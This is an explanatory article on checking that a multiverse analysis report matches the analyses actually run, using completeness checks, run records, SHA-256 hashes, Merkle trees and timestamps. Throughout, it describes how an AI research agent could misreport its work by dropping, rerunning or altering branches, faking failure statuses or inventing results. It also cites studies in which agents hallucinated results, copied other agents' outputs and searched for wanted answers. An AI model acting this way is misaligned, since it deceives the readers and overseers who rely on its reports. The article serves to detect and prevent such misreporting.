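# Verifying that a reported multiverse matches the analyses actually run

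## What a multiverse report claims and how it can differ from the analyses run

Multiverse analysis is a statistical method in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis on the same data and report all the results. Researchers more commonly try several versions and report one or a few. A multiverse report is only useful if it matches the work behind it. Someone who runs 200 versions and reports only the 80 that look best is still reporting selectively, but in a more impressive format. Verifying a multiverse report means checking that the analyses in it are the ones the researcher or AI system ran, with none missing or changed.

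The method starts from the fact that raw data do not fix a result. Analysts have to decide which observations to exclude, how to code answers and which other variables to adjust for. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method for several disciplines, describe such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, coined the name and showed what the method can do to a published finding. They took a study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had reported that women's religiosity varies with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In the first sample, of 275 women, the p-value was 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers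 call a result "significant" when it is below 0.05.)

Steegen et al. listed five decisions behind that number, including which cycle days count as fertile (five options) and who counts as single (three options). Together, the options give 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for instance because they measured cycle length one way when excluding women and another way when dating the next cycle. Removing these left 120. Only 7 of the 120 gave a significant result, compared with 88 of 210 in the second sample, and readers of the original paper could not have known either figure.

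A *decision* is a point where the analyst must choose, and its *options* are the choices available there. A *branch* is a complete analysis with one option chosen at every decision. Many papers call a branch a specification or a universe.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) develops a closely related method with three steps. First, the analyst lists all reasonable branches, which are those that fit the theory, are expected to be statistically valid, and do not duplicate each other (taking the logarithm of x+1 and of x+1.1 would be a duplicate). Second, the analyst estimates every branch and draws a plot with two panels. The upper panel has one dot per branch, sorted from the lowest estimate to the highest, and marks below each dot show which options that branch took, so a reader can see which choices raise or lower the estimate. Third, the analyst tests the branches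 jointly by randomly shuffling the variable of interest, which breaks any real link with the outcome, and re-estimating every branch on the shuffled data. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a curve as striking as the real one.

"Specification Curve Analysis" uses the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people as its main example. Five analytic decisions gave 1,728 branches. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

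The joint test shows why completeness matters. If an analyst picks branches after seeing their results, the curves from shuffled data don't go through the same selection, so the real curve looks stronger by comparison than it should.

### Why full reporting is proposed for AI research agents

A research agent is an AI system that writes and runs analysis code and reports the results with little human help. Computation was already fast before such agents existed. A normal computer can run 1,000 different regressions in seconds, according to *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a book on the method. The main expense was researchers' time. When 164 finance teams tested the same six hypotheses on shared data, the work took 343 researchers roughly 27 person-years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a version of that study with 150 AI agents for $1,558 in about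 25 hours. They estimate that a multiverse analysis of one published paper takes hours of agent time and costs tens of dollars, and they have since had agents run multiverses for hundreds of papers.

Being able to run many analyses easily makes it easier to report them all, but also easier to fish for a result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a fixed dataset, hypothesis and target quantity, in 4,946 runs over three datasets. Even among the runs that passed a check for methodological validity, agents reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Anyone who wants a particular answer can keep launching agents until one reaches it, and the reported run may contain no mistakes. Bertran and colleagues propose that any AI-generated analysis should come with multiverse-style reporting and the exact prompts.

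The problem can recur under that proposal, because a multiverse report can also be selective. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a psychology tutorial, warns that analysts can still add or omit pathways selectively. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, can imagine researchers leaving out whole multiverses that do not support their conclusion. Gao and Xiao (2026) point out in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* that if referees expect every result to survive every check, authors may respond by reporting only the checks that pass.

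### The parts of the claim

Whoever files a multiverse report asserts four things, usually without spelling them out:

- The agent declared these branches before it had any of their results.
- It ran each branch once, as described.
- The results in the report are the results of those runs.
- It ran nothing else on the data.

The *declared set* is the list of branches that the agent fixes in advance. Simonsohn and colleagues suggested that researchers could preregister a specification curve by filing this list publicly before running it. A branch may run more than once, because code crashes and restarting it is normal. The useful unit is therefore the *attempt*, which is one execution of one branch, whether it succeeds, fails or is later replaced. A second attempt does no harm if the reader can see both.

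The claim that no other analyses were run is the hardest to support, because such analyses may have left no trace. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes hypothetical statistical software with a "super log file" that records every regression a researcher runs on the data and graphs them all at the end. Researchers could then see an estimate only if they were also willing to show it. The chapter presents this as an ideal that is impractical for day-to-day work.

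Rohrer and colleagues would say that a multiverse report doesn't need to be checked against the analyses actually run. "The multiverse is not forensic", they write, and it requires no record of which analyses anyone did. That seems right for the use they start from, in which a critic maps the analyses that could have been done in a published study, and it makes no difference which of them were tried. But an agent that must report its own multiverse is describing what it did, and that description can be false.

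Verification cannot settle the separate dispute over whether the declared set was a good one. Steegen et al. call the listing of options inherently subjective, and Simonsohn and colleagues expect competent researchers to draw up different lists. The choice of list can decide the conclusion. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology and concluded that any association is small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their decisions, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. Both teams may have reported every branch faithfully. A faithful report of a badly chosen set would pass verification, which checks only whether the report matches the runs, but readers could then argue about the set with all of its results in view.

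### An example with 144 branches

In an invented study, an AI agent analyses whether new street lighting reduced road accidents in a city's districts. The agent declares five decisions.

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Districts to exclude | none; the one with the most accidents; the three with the most | 3 |
| Scale of the outcome | number of accidents; logarithm of that number plus one | 2 |
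| Variables to adjust for | none; traffic; weather; both | 4 |
| Statistical model | linear regression; Poisson regression | 2 |
| Months compared before and after | 3; 6; 12; 24 | 4 |

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations, but the 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 that pair the log scale with Poisson regression make no sense. Poisson regression is a model for counts, which are whole numbers, and it already works with the logarithm of the expected count. Accident numbers that the agent has put on a log scale are mostly no longer whole numbers, and the model would in effect take the logarithm a second time. Removing these combinations leaves 144 branches.

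*multiverse* (2023), a paper on a package for the statistical language R, calls such incompatibilities "procedural dependencies", and the package lets analysts write them into the code. An analyst can also avoid this one by merging the two decisions. In the paper's version of the hurricane study, a single choice of model also determines whether the death toll is logged. Here the merged decision would have three options (linear on counts, linear on logs, Poisson on counts), and 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 gives 144 directly. Either way, the declared set has to include the rule for excluding combinations. Otherwise, a reader who multiplies out the options and finds 48 branches missing cannot tell whether they were excluded for a sound reason or because it was convenient.

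### Dropped, rerun and altered branches

Suppose that 30 of the 144 branches show a significant fall in accidents, which is 21%. The other 114 show nothing significant.

A **dropped** branch is a declared branch that is missing from the report. If the agent hides 60 of the 114 non-significant branches, the report shows 30 significant results out of 84. The lighting then seems to work in 36% of the analyses, compared with 21% in the full set, even though every number in the report is correct. To push the share above one half, the agent would have to hide 85 non-significant branches. The agent could also drop a whole option, such as the 24-month comparison. That would remove 36 branches, and the remaining 108 would form a grid that looks complete to anyone who hasn't seen the original declaration.

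A **rerun** branch is one that the agent ran more than once while reporting only one of the results. Rerunning can change the result only if the analysis involves chance, as many do. Suppose each branch gets its p-value from 500 random shuffles of the data, and one branch's p-value would settle at 0.06 with unlimited shuffles. A single run of that branch has roughly a 15% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. An agent that runs it five times and keeps the lowest p-value has about a 56% chance of reporting a significant result, without changing the code or the data.

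An **altered** branch is one whose code, data or result differs from what the agent reports. The agent may report a Poisson regression when the script switched to a linear one after the Poisson model failed to fit. The branch may be labeled as excluding three districts when the data file lacks four. Or the agent may report 0.04 when the output was 0.06.

Rerunning or altering branches can inflate the share of significant results with fewer changes than dropping branches. Hiding 60 branches raised the share to 36%. Turning 22 non-significant results into significant ones raises it to the same level (52 of 144) while all 144 branches stay in the report. A reader who only counts branches would notice the missing branches but not the changed results.

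### Three causes

The report with 84 branches could result from honest error, carelessness, or the agent's incentive to make the result look better. The report would look the same in each case, but the cause determines whose records a reader can rely on.

An honest error occurs when the agent does the work but something goes wrong before the results reach the report. For example, a script may silently skip every model that fails to fit. If Poisson models fail mainly in the three-month comparison, where many districts have no accidents, the missing results will cluster there and may bias the overall findings. Comparing the agent's own files with the declared set of analyses will usually reveal the error, because nobody has tried to hide it in the records.

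A careless agent has no stake in the answer, but its report may not match what it computed. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents produced confident reports with entirely hallucinated results, and others recalled published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset provided. In trial runs, Gao and Xiao found that agents located and copied other agents' outputs until the researchers isolated them from one another. An agent's own log is weak evidence, because the agent can invent a log entry as easily as a result. The record has to come from the machine that executed the code. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor, itself a language model, the full transcript of every run, including all tool calls and intermediate outputs. They consider this access critical for verifying that the reported numbers match what the code computed.

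An agent may also gain from a better-looking result, for instance because its user asked for support for a hypothesis or its training rewarded positive findings. Bertran and colleagues tested the effect of the user's request by varying the prompt. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to search for a confirming analysis. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the prompt with the strongest encouragement and 23% under a neutral one. This screening narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

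The experiment shows that agents will often search for the wanted answer when a user pushes for it, and that user may well be the person who files the report. It covered only single analyses by models from 2025, and the agents that searched for support did so on instruction, so it does not show that an agent would leave analyses out of a multiverse report unasked. When the person filing the report has pushed for an answer, a reader has to assume that the agent knows which checks are coming and will choose what to leave out accordingly. A record is then worth very little if the agent can edit it or starts it only after getting the convenient results.

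## Accounting for every declared branch

Dropped branches are the easiest kind of selective reporting to detect, because the reader only has to compare two lists: the branches that the agent declared and the branches in its report. The report is *complete* if it contains every identifier in the declared set exactly once and no others, and if it gives each branch one final status. Four statuses are enough:

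- estimated, if the branch ran and produced the result shown;
- failed, if it ran but gave no usable result;
- excluded, if a rule in the declaration takes it out;
- duplicate, if it repeats the analysis of another declared branch, which the report names.

The "excluded" status is for branches removed by rules that depend on the data. The rule against combining Poisson regression with the log scale needs no data, so it removes 48 combinations before the declared set exists. A rule such as "leave out any branch with fewer than ten districts" takes effect only after the agent has applied the exclusions, so the branches it removes are already in the declared set and keep their rows in the report.

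An identifier should spell out the branch's options, as in "no exclusions, log scale, traffic, linear, 12 months". Plain numbers are riskier because software may assign them after removing some branches, which leaves no gap in the numbering to show that any are missing.

The check takes four steps:

1. Multiply out the declared options and apply the declared incompatibility rules. Call the result D.
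2. List the identifiers in the report. If none appears twice, they form the set R.
3. Find the identifiers in D but not in R (missing) and those in R but not in D (undeclared). Both lists must be empty.
4. Confirm each status. An estimated branch needs a result, a failed one an error message or warning, an excluded one a declared rule that applies to it, and a duplicate the name of its twin.

In the lighting study, D has 144 members. For the report with 84 rows, step 3 returns 60 missing branches. For the report without the 24-month comparison, it returns 36, and all 36 identifiers contain "24 months", so the reader can see which option is missing. Counting rows would also reveal that branches were missing in both cases. But if the agent replaced the 24-month comparison with an undeclared 18-month one, the report would have 144 rows again. Step 3 would then return 36 missing branches and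 36 undeclared ones.

To check that every declared branch is accounted for, the reader needs the original declaration. An agent that can rewrite the declaration to match its report will always pass this check, so it has to commit to the declaration beforehand, for instance by publishing a hash of it.

### How software generates the declared set

Analysts rarely write out the branches by hand. Gu, Jun and Althoff describe the usual process in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst writes one file with all decisions and options, and software compiles it into a separate script for each branch, plus a summary table of the options each script uses. That table records the declared set in a form a program can check. Branches can still disappear before the software writes the table, or between the table and the report.

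In the R package *multiverse*, the analyst marks each decision in the code with the `branch` function and adds conditions to exclude incompatible combinations of options. MU Collective's *Declaring conditions in the multiverse*, a guide from the package's developers, rebuilds the multiverse analysis of the second sample in the menstrual-cycle study from Steegen et al. Five decisions give 270 combinations, and two conditions remove 60, leaving 210. The package's table of branches omits the 60 excluded combinations. A reader can recompute them from the conditions in the code but cannot tell from the table alone that they existed.

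Recomputing the number of branches can show that a reimplemented multiverse has a different declared set from the original. MU Collective's *Example multiverse implementation* redoes the hurricane study of Simonsohn and colleagues, which had 1,728 branches. The new version's conditions allow 7 of the 12 combinations of two modelling decisions, and multiplying these by the options for the other decisions gives 2,016 branches. The extra 288 branches are what one more allowed combination of those two decisions would add. The implementation is a teaching example, and nobody gains from the difference.

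Branches can also be lost after the run. MU Collective point out that users can filter the table before extracting results from it. One line of ordinary code can drop a branch this way, and that line is the only trace of the omission.

The R package multitool expands the analyst's list of decisions, called a blueprint, into a grid with one row per branch. The example in R-universe's package guide *Run your Pipeline* has three on/off filters, three predictors and two outcomes, so the grid has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 rows. After the run, each row holds the branch's options, code, results and any warnings. A reader can also print a single branch's code before it runs, as R-universe's *Check and Test your Blueprint* shows, and compare it with the options in the row.

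The analyst in this example never typed the "off" options. According to *Defining an Analysis Pipeline Blueprint*, multitool always generates a "do nothing" alternative for a filter. The current development version also has a `remove_do_nothing` setting, documented in Young and Vermeent's *multitool*. Switching it on for all three filters would leave 6 of the 48 branches. Those 6 would look like a complete grid unless the reader noticed that one word in the code.

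The Python toolbox Comet has three settings that change the declared set, and Comet Toolbox's *Source code for comet.multiverse* shows how they work. The `remove` setting drops combinations that match a rule before Comet numbers the rest. If an analyst used it for the lighting study, the console would print that 48 of 192 branches were removed, and the summary table would list the remaining 144, numbered 1 to 144. Comet saves the full list of options but not the rule, so someone with only the saved files can work out that 48 combinations are missing but not why.

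With `exclude`, Comet keeps the combination but blanks one of its decisions. An analyst could blank the outcome scale whenever the model is Poisson. The 48 Poisson branches on the log scale would then become copies of the 48 on plain counts, and 192 scripts would run when only 144 were needed. The third setting, `deduplicate`, collapses such copies. The documentation describes it as on by default, but the code applies it only if the analyst has also specified an order for the decisions.

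The console message about duplicates is also unreliable. Without an order, the code sets its counter of removed duplicates to the total number of branches, so with detailed messages on, Comet would report 192 duplicates removed even though all 192 scripts were still there. The code does remove duplicates when there is an order, but it adds zero to the counter. Readers should compare the saved files instead.

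### Failed, duplicate and missing branches

How much a missing or doubtful branch matters depends on where the significant results are. The lighting study has 30 significant results, which the table below breaks down by model and period. Each cell covers 12 branches (three exclusions times four sets of adjustment variables). Twelve of the 144 branches have no usable result.

| Significant results | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | All |
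|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, number of accidents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear, log scale | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Poisson | no result | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 |

The 12 Poisson models for three months do not converge. Software fits a Poisson regression by adjusting a first guess step by step until the estimates stop changing, and with few accidents the estimates may never settle. Of the 144 declared branches, 30 (21%) gave significant results. The share is 23% if we count only the 132 branches that produced a result, and it would have been 29% (42 of 144) if all 12 failures had come out significant. A reader who knows the number of failures can work out this range, so the report should give that number next to the percentage.

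When a model fails to converge, R usually issues a warning but still returns an estimate, so an agent could keep the estimates it likes and mark the rest as failed. To prevent this, the declaration should list which warnings count as failure, and the run record should include the warnings for every branch, even those the agent reports as estimated. The same warning must then always lead to the same status. In multitool, the results table includes the warnings. In the R package multiverse, the table's error column stays empty unless the code stops with an error, so a model that failed to converge with only a warning looks the same there as one that converged.

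Another solution is to change the model. The original hurricane study used negative binomial regression, another model for counts, which caused fitting problems. In its hurricane example, MU Collective used Poisson regression instead so that no model would fail, and warned that the results may differ slightly. This change is unobjectionable because it is public and applies to every branch with that option. Silently switching models only where the declared model failed would count as altering branches.

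A branch that **crashes** gives no number, and a single fault can crash a large part of the grid. If a gap in the weather file stops the script, all 72 branches that adjust for weather fail. If 9 of the 30 significant results would have been among them, 21 of the remaining 72 branches are significant, or 29%. The important records are the error message and a second attempt. A missing value in a file should be repaired, and "failed" is an acceptable final status only if the branch still crashes after a reasonable repair or the report explains why no repair was possible.

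The packages handle crashes differently. In multiverse, the file *R/execute.R* catches the error, prints a warning, stores the message with the branch and continues. According to MU Collective's *NEWS*, the table has had its error column since version 0.6.1, dated July 2022. In Comet, a crash stops the whole run. The results of finished branches stay in a temporary folder, and after the next run Comet merges whatever it finds there. An analyst who fixes the code and runs only the remaining branches can therefore end up with a results file that contains all 144 identifiers but combines results from two versions of the code.

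**Duplicates** can appear unintentionally. For example, if the accident file covers only 12 months on either side of the installation, the 24-month comparison uses the same rows as the 12-month one, and the 36 branches in the last column repeat the 36 beside them. Counting each analysis once gives 18 of 108, or 17%. If instead the 48 Poisson branches run twice, as they would under Comet's `exclude` setting, the share rises to 50 of 192, or 26%, because the model with the most significant results now fills half the grid.

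It seems right to count duplicate branches once, since Simonsohn and colleagues ask for a set without duplicates. But the agent must not treat two branches as duplicates just because they are similar. Estimates that match after rounding are weak evidence of duplication. The record should show that both branches fitted the same model to the same rows of data, and the report should list each duplicate pair.

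Agents and people also run **only a subset**, often for good reasons such as cost. If the agent runs just the 12- and 24-month comparisons and presents them as the multiverse, it reports 24 of 72, or 33%. A random half of the 144 would give between 14% and 28% in more than 95% of draws. A subset is fine if the agent declares in advance either the smaller set itself or the random sampling method and seed. There is deliberately no status for "not run", so a report in which 72 branches never ran is incomplete, whatever the reason.

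Software makes it easy to overlook a partial run. The example in multitool's *R/run-multiverse.R* (May 2024 version) builds a grid of several hundred rows and runs the first ten. The function joins the results to whatever grid it received, so the output is a table of ten branches with no sign of the others. In Comet, the summary table still lists every branch after a partial run, and comparing it with the results shows that some are missing. Comet doesn't make that comparison itself, and even after a partial run it reports that the multiverse analysis "completed without any errors".

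In the R package multiverse, a branch that never ran has the same empty error entry as one that ran cleanly. The October 2024 version of *R/execute.R* also seems to have a bug. When a user runs several chosen branches, the code gives all of them the error entry of the first, so if the first works and the third crashes, the crash goes unrecorded. An empty error column is therefore not evidence that a branch ran, and a branch should be labeled "estimated" only if it produced an estimate.

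The most troublesome case is an exclusion rule that the agent adds after seeing results. Suppose it now decides, as many statisticians would, that linear regression is unsuitable for accident counts. The rule removes 96 branches, 10 of them significant, and leaves 20 significant results in 48 branches, or 42%. The agent also has a respectable reason to leave out the 12 failed branches, which brings the share to 20 of 36, or 56%, compared with 21% before either exclusion.

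This exclusion differs from an honest one only in its timing, which the code does not show. A condition added to multiverse or Comet on the last day looks just like one added on the first. The reader therefore needs a copy of the declaration dated before the first result. If the rule is not in that copy, the 96 branches keep their status as estimated, and the agent can argue for the rule in the text and print 42% next to 21%. The late rule may well be correct, and readers can judge that once they have both numbers.

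### Changes during debugging

Much of this happens while people are fixing errors, when they have good reason to edit the code and may already have seen some results. Gu and colleagues inserted common bugs into multiverses from real studies and watched 13 analysts debug them. The analysts had strong backgrounds in statistics but were new to multiverse analysis. Each worked for about two hours, first with the existing tool, Boba, and then with a prototype debugger.

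Running the whole multiverse took too long, so the analysts looked for shortcuts. One fixed a bug and then spot-checked three branches instead of rerunning them all. Another shrank the multiverse by commenting out the options unrelated to her bug. Twelve of the 13 tried to repair a bug in one branch's script before making similar changes in the shared file. Most of those who tried to trace errors through the summary table gave up, because it had hundreds of entries in no meaningful order.

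All of these are sensible ways to debug, but each can affect the report. If the analyst of the lighting study comments out the 24-month option and forgets to restore it, the next compilation produces a new summary table without that option, and the results match the new table. Only the first table shows that the option is missing, so the run record has to keep every version of the table and the reason for each change. A fix made in only one branch's script is harder to catch, because that branch keeps its identifier but no longer runs the same code as the other branches.

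The prototype could also run a small selection of branches in which every option occurs at least once. In seven multiverses, this cut the number of branches to run by over 98%. For the lighting study, four branches would be enough. But the 12 failures occur only in branches that combine Poisson regression with the three-month comparison, and a selection of four may not include that pair. Gu and colleagues consider such errors rare. Even so, if the selected branches run without errors, that is weak evidence of how many of the 144 branches will fail.

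Some bugs raise no error. Gu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to filter the data only for some models but forgets to write that condition. Every branch runs and produces a result, but some branches are not the analyses the analyst meant to declare.

The study involved people and had no reporting stage, so it doesn't show how often such edits remain in a published multiverse or how AI agents behave.

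### Invented rows

One could object that an agent willing to hide 60 branches could satisfy completeness by inventing 60 results. A full table of invented numbers passes steps 1 to 3, and it also passes step 4 if "needs a result" only means that the cell contains a number.

The objection is correct, and Comet Toolbox does little to prevent made-up results. Its `add_results` function adds a new column to the saved results and is meant for derived quantities, such as the difference between two measures. When the function receives a plain list, it checks that there is one value per branch and writes the values in. If a measure of that name already exists, the new values replace it. An agent could pass `add_results` 144 made-up p-values, and Comet's plotting functions would treat them like computed ones.

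Branch statuses are just as easy to fake. The agent can mark 60 non-significant branches as failed, attach an error message to each, and report that 30 of the 84 estimated branches were significant. This is the same 36% it would get by leaving the 60 branches out, but the report is formally complete because every declared branch has a status.

Still, the agent is worse off than if it had dropped the branches, because it has had to publish 60 specific claims that a certain analysis does not run on certain data. Anyone with the code and the data can test a few of them, and 60 failures out of 144 would make most readers want to. Invented results can be tested in the same way. A complete list also lets a checker sample at random from all 144 branches, whereas a sample from a report with 84 rows could never include the other 60. But the list itself is not evidence that any of the 144 numbers was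 computed. That evidence has to come from the files, the logs and the reruns.

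## Fixing data, code and results with content hashes

A reader can reliably compare a report with its declared set only if nobody has quietly edited either of them. A content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, exposes such edits because anyone who has the file can compute the hash again and compare it with the original.

The most common choice is SHA-256, which reduces a file of almost any size to 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible. The best known general method needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

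Without the second property, an agent could prepare two versions of its results with the same hash, publish the hash, and decide later which version to show. Shortened hashes make this possible. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), which reports experiments on AI agents, prints only the first 16 characters of its hashes in a table. Finding two files that agree in those 16 characters takes about four billion attempts, which ordinary hardware can do in minutes. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but a reader who doesn't trust the agent needs all 64 characters.

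### What to hash for one branch

A branch has five inputs (data, code, options, random seed and software environment) and one output. The table shows how the agent in the lighting study could change each one unnoticed if the run record did not include its hash.

| Item | Change that would go unseen |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The agent deletes a fourth district from the file for a branch labelled as excluding three. |
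| Code | The script switches to linear regression whenever the Poisson model fails to fit. |
| Options | All branches share one script, which reads its options from a settings file. The agent runs the 12-month setting and files the result under 24 months. |
| Random seed | The agent tries five seeds and keeps the lowest p-value. |
| Software environment | A different version of the statistics package has a looser test for convergence, and some of the 12 failed branches now return an estimate. |
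| Output | The agent changes 0.06 to 0.04 in the results file after the run. |

The seed is the number from which software generates its random shuffles, so the same seed gives the same shuffles. The agent has to fix the seed before the run, because if it only records the seed afterward, it may have tried others first. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), another set of experiments on AI agents, fixed 900 seeds in advance.

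The software environment is easy to overlook. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI research assistant that fingerprints every file the agent's actions touch, but acknowledges that this log does not yet capture the software environment. The paper cites a study by Samuel and Mietchen that shows why this matters. Of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software would install, only 879 reproduced the original result, and missing or unusable libraries were the largest single cause of failure. *AcroMELD* (2026), a paper on recovering fillable forms from PDFs, includes the environment by identifying each run with its data, its settings and a hash that covers both the code and the lock files, which list the exact version of every package.

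For each branch, the agent can write the identifier, options, seed and remaining hashes into a short text file, which is the branch's entry in the run record. Before the run, the entry contains only the inputs. Afterwards, the agent saves a second version with the output hash added and leaves the first unchanged.

### Pipelines that identify each step by a hash

Several common tools compute such hashes automatically. Git, the standard version-control system, stores each file under a hash of its contents. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, and its hash depends on every file in it and on the previous commit. Reporting one commit hash therefore identifies all the code used in the analysis, provided that the agent ran exactly that code.

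*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects a claim in its earlier drafts that every experiment had recorded its Git commit. Only 6,084 of 27,877 trial records (21.8%) included one, and all 6,084 were labeled "dirty", meaning that the project contained uncommitted edits. A reader who looked up those commits would have found a version without the edits. For at least one collection of results, the commits alone are not enough to recover the exact code.

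DVC (Data Version Control) extends the idea to large data files. It keeps the data outside Git and puts their hash in a small text file that Git tracks. Nix and Guix do something similar for software, installing each package in a folder whose name normally includes a hash of everything used to build it, such as the source code, the compiler and the other packages it needs. Two builds from the same inputs can still differ slightly, for instance if the build writes the current date into a file.

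DVC normally uses MD5, and Git has long used SHA-1. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash for both functions. They are adequate for detecting accidental changes, but a reader who suspects the agent should ask for a separate list of SHA-256 hashes.

Workflow software also uses hashes to avoid repeating computations. Before running a step, it hashes the step's inputs and, if a result is already stored under that hash, returns it instead of running the step. This works well as long as the hash covers every input that affects the result. Programmers easily miss one, such as a helper script, a package version or a file that the code downloads while running.

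Suppose the cache in the lighting study identifies the weather file by name, and the agent corrects an error in the file without renaming it. The 72 branches that adjust for weather then return their old results. If the run record lists the hash of the corrected file next to the hash of the old output, both hashes are accurate, but the output did not come from that file. Rerunning the branches through the same cache would return the old results again and seem to confirm them. The simplest remedy is to empty the cache and run all 144 branches once for the report.

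### One hash for all 144 branches

The agent could publish 144 hashes, one per branch. A *Merkle tree* reduces them to a single hash, the *root*, and still lets a reader check each branch separately. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines such a tree for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and notes that the mechanism works for any kind of data.

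The agent starts by hashing each branch's entry, which gives 144 *leaves*. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. If the number of leaves is not a power of two, the definition splits the list at the largest power of two below it, so the first 128 branches form one part and the last 16 form the other:

root(144) = SHA-256(1 ‖ root(first 128) ‖ root(last 16))

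The sign ‖ means "followed by". The 1 marks a hash of two hashes, and the agent puts a 0 in front of each branch's entry before hashing it. The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a branch. Changing any character in any of the 144 entries changes that entry's leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that branch 57 is in the tree, the agent supplies its entry and the hashes that the reader needs to recompute the root:

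1. The reader hashes the entry to get the leaf.
2. The reader combines it with the neighbouring leaf, then with the hashes for neighbouring blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 branches. That takes seven hashes and gives the root of the first 128.
3. An eighth hash, for the last 16 branches, completes the tree.
4. The reader compares the result with the published root.

Each hash takes 32 bytes, so this *inclusion proof* is 256 bytes long. A proof for one of the last 16 branches needs only five hashes. In a multiverse with a million branches, each proof would need at most 20 hashes, because doubling the number of branches adds only one.

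An inclusion proof for one branch gives no information about the others. An agent hiding 60 of 144 branches can build a tree from the remaining 84 and supply a valid proof for each. It can also build the tree from all 144 and withhold the proofs for the 60 it wants to hide.

The agent can show that nothing is missing by publishing all the entries. The reader then rebuilds the root from the complete list and compares the identifiers with the declared set. If the entries are too large or confidential to publish, the agent can instead fix the number of branches and their order in the declaration. The reader knows which branch belongs at each position from 1 to 144 and can ask for any of them. If the agent cannot produce 60 of the entries, ten random requests will include at least one of those 60 more than 99% of the time.

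A *sparse* Merkle tree has a place for every possible entry, so it can also prove that a place is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) develops such trees for clinical research. An agent could use one to prove that its record contains no branch with an 18-month comparison. The proof would cover only the record, so the agent might still have run that branch elsewhere.

Most readers don't need a hash tree for 144 short text files. The hashes together take up 4,608 bytes, and a plain list is easier to check. A tree becomes useful when there are many thousands of branches or when different readers may see only some of the results. With either a list or a tree, somebody has to be able to open the files. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) publishes the hashes of its stored files but withholds the files themselves, and acknowledges that an independent recount requires access to them. Until the files are available,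 the hashes only prevent them from being swapped unnoticed.

### Dating the declared set

To catch exclusion rules added late, readers need to know that the declaration is older than the results, but a hash doesn't show when a document was written. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents drift in long sessions, publishes the hashes of 15 planning documents and notes this limitation. The hashes show that the documents are unchanged since they were hashed, but the evidence that the plans came first is the dates written at the top.

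A *commitment* is a hash that someone publishes at a known time. The agent can commit to its declaration without revealing it, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file. This secrecy fails if the content is easy to guess. A p-value with three decimals has only 1,001 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this, and the agent reveals the number with the file.

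The agent can use a timestamping authority to date the declaration. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The agent sends the authority a hash, so the authority never receives the declaration itself. The authority adds the current time and a serial number, signs everything with a key reserved for this purpose, and returns the result as a *token*. Anyone with the declaration and the token can later check the signature and confirm that the declaration existed before the stamped time.

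This protects against backdating, but an agent could still obtain tokens for 20 different declarations and reveal only the one that suits its results. The standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token, so the other 19 could stay hidden. A public registry makes this riskier, because it would list several declarations for the same study under the same name.

A public log can also supply the date, but its operator might show different versions to different readers. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, argued that readers could detect this efficiently by comparing roots. The later version of the standard is more cautious and treats each log as a third party that readers have to trust. Publishing the root in two unrelated places is an easy precaution.

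Some researchers already combine several of these methods. For one experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, the researchers hashed 25 files, including the analysis script, and timestamped them with OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. They also uploaded the whole package to the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository for research plans and data. They could not start the experiment until they had downloaded the package from OSF and confirmed that it matched their local copy byte for byte.

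Such procedures can still go wrong. In one study in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, the researchers obtained the OpenTimestamps proofs only after the run had started, so the claim that the plan came first depends on OSF's server time and their own logs.

### A study that committed its plans first

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) applied some of these methods to research agents. In five runs, an AI agent chose a question, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. These were ordinary studies rather than multiverses, but they had the same problem of showing that the plan came before the results.

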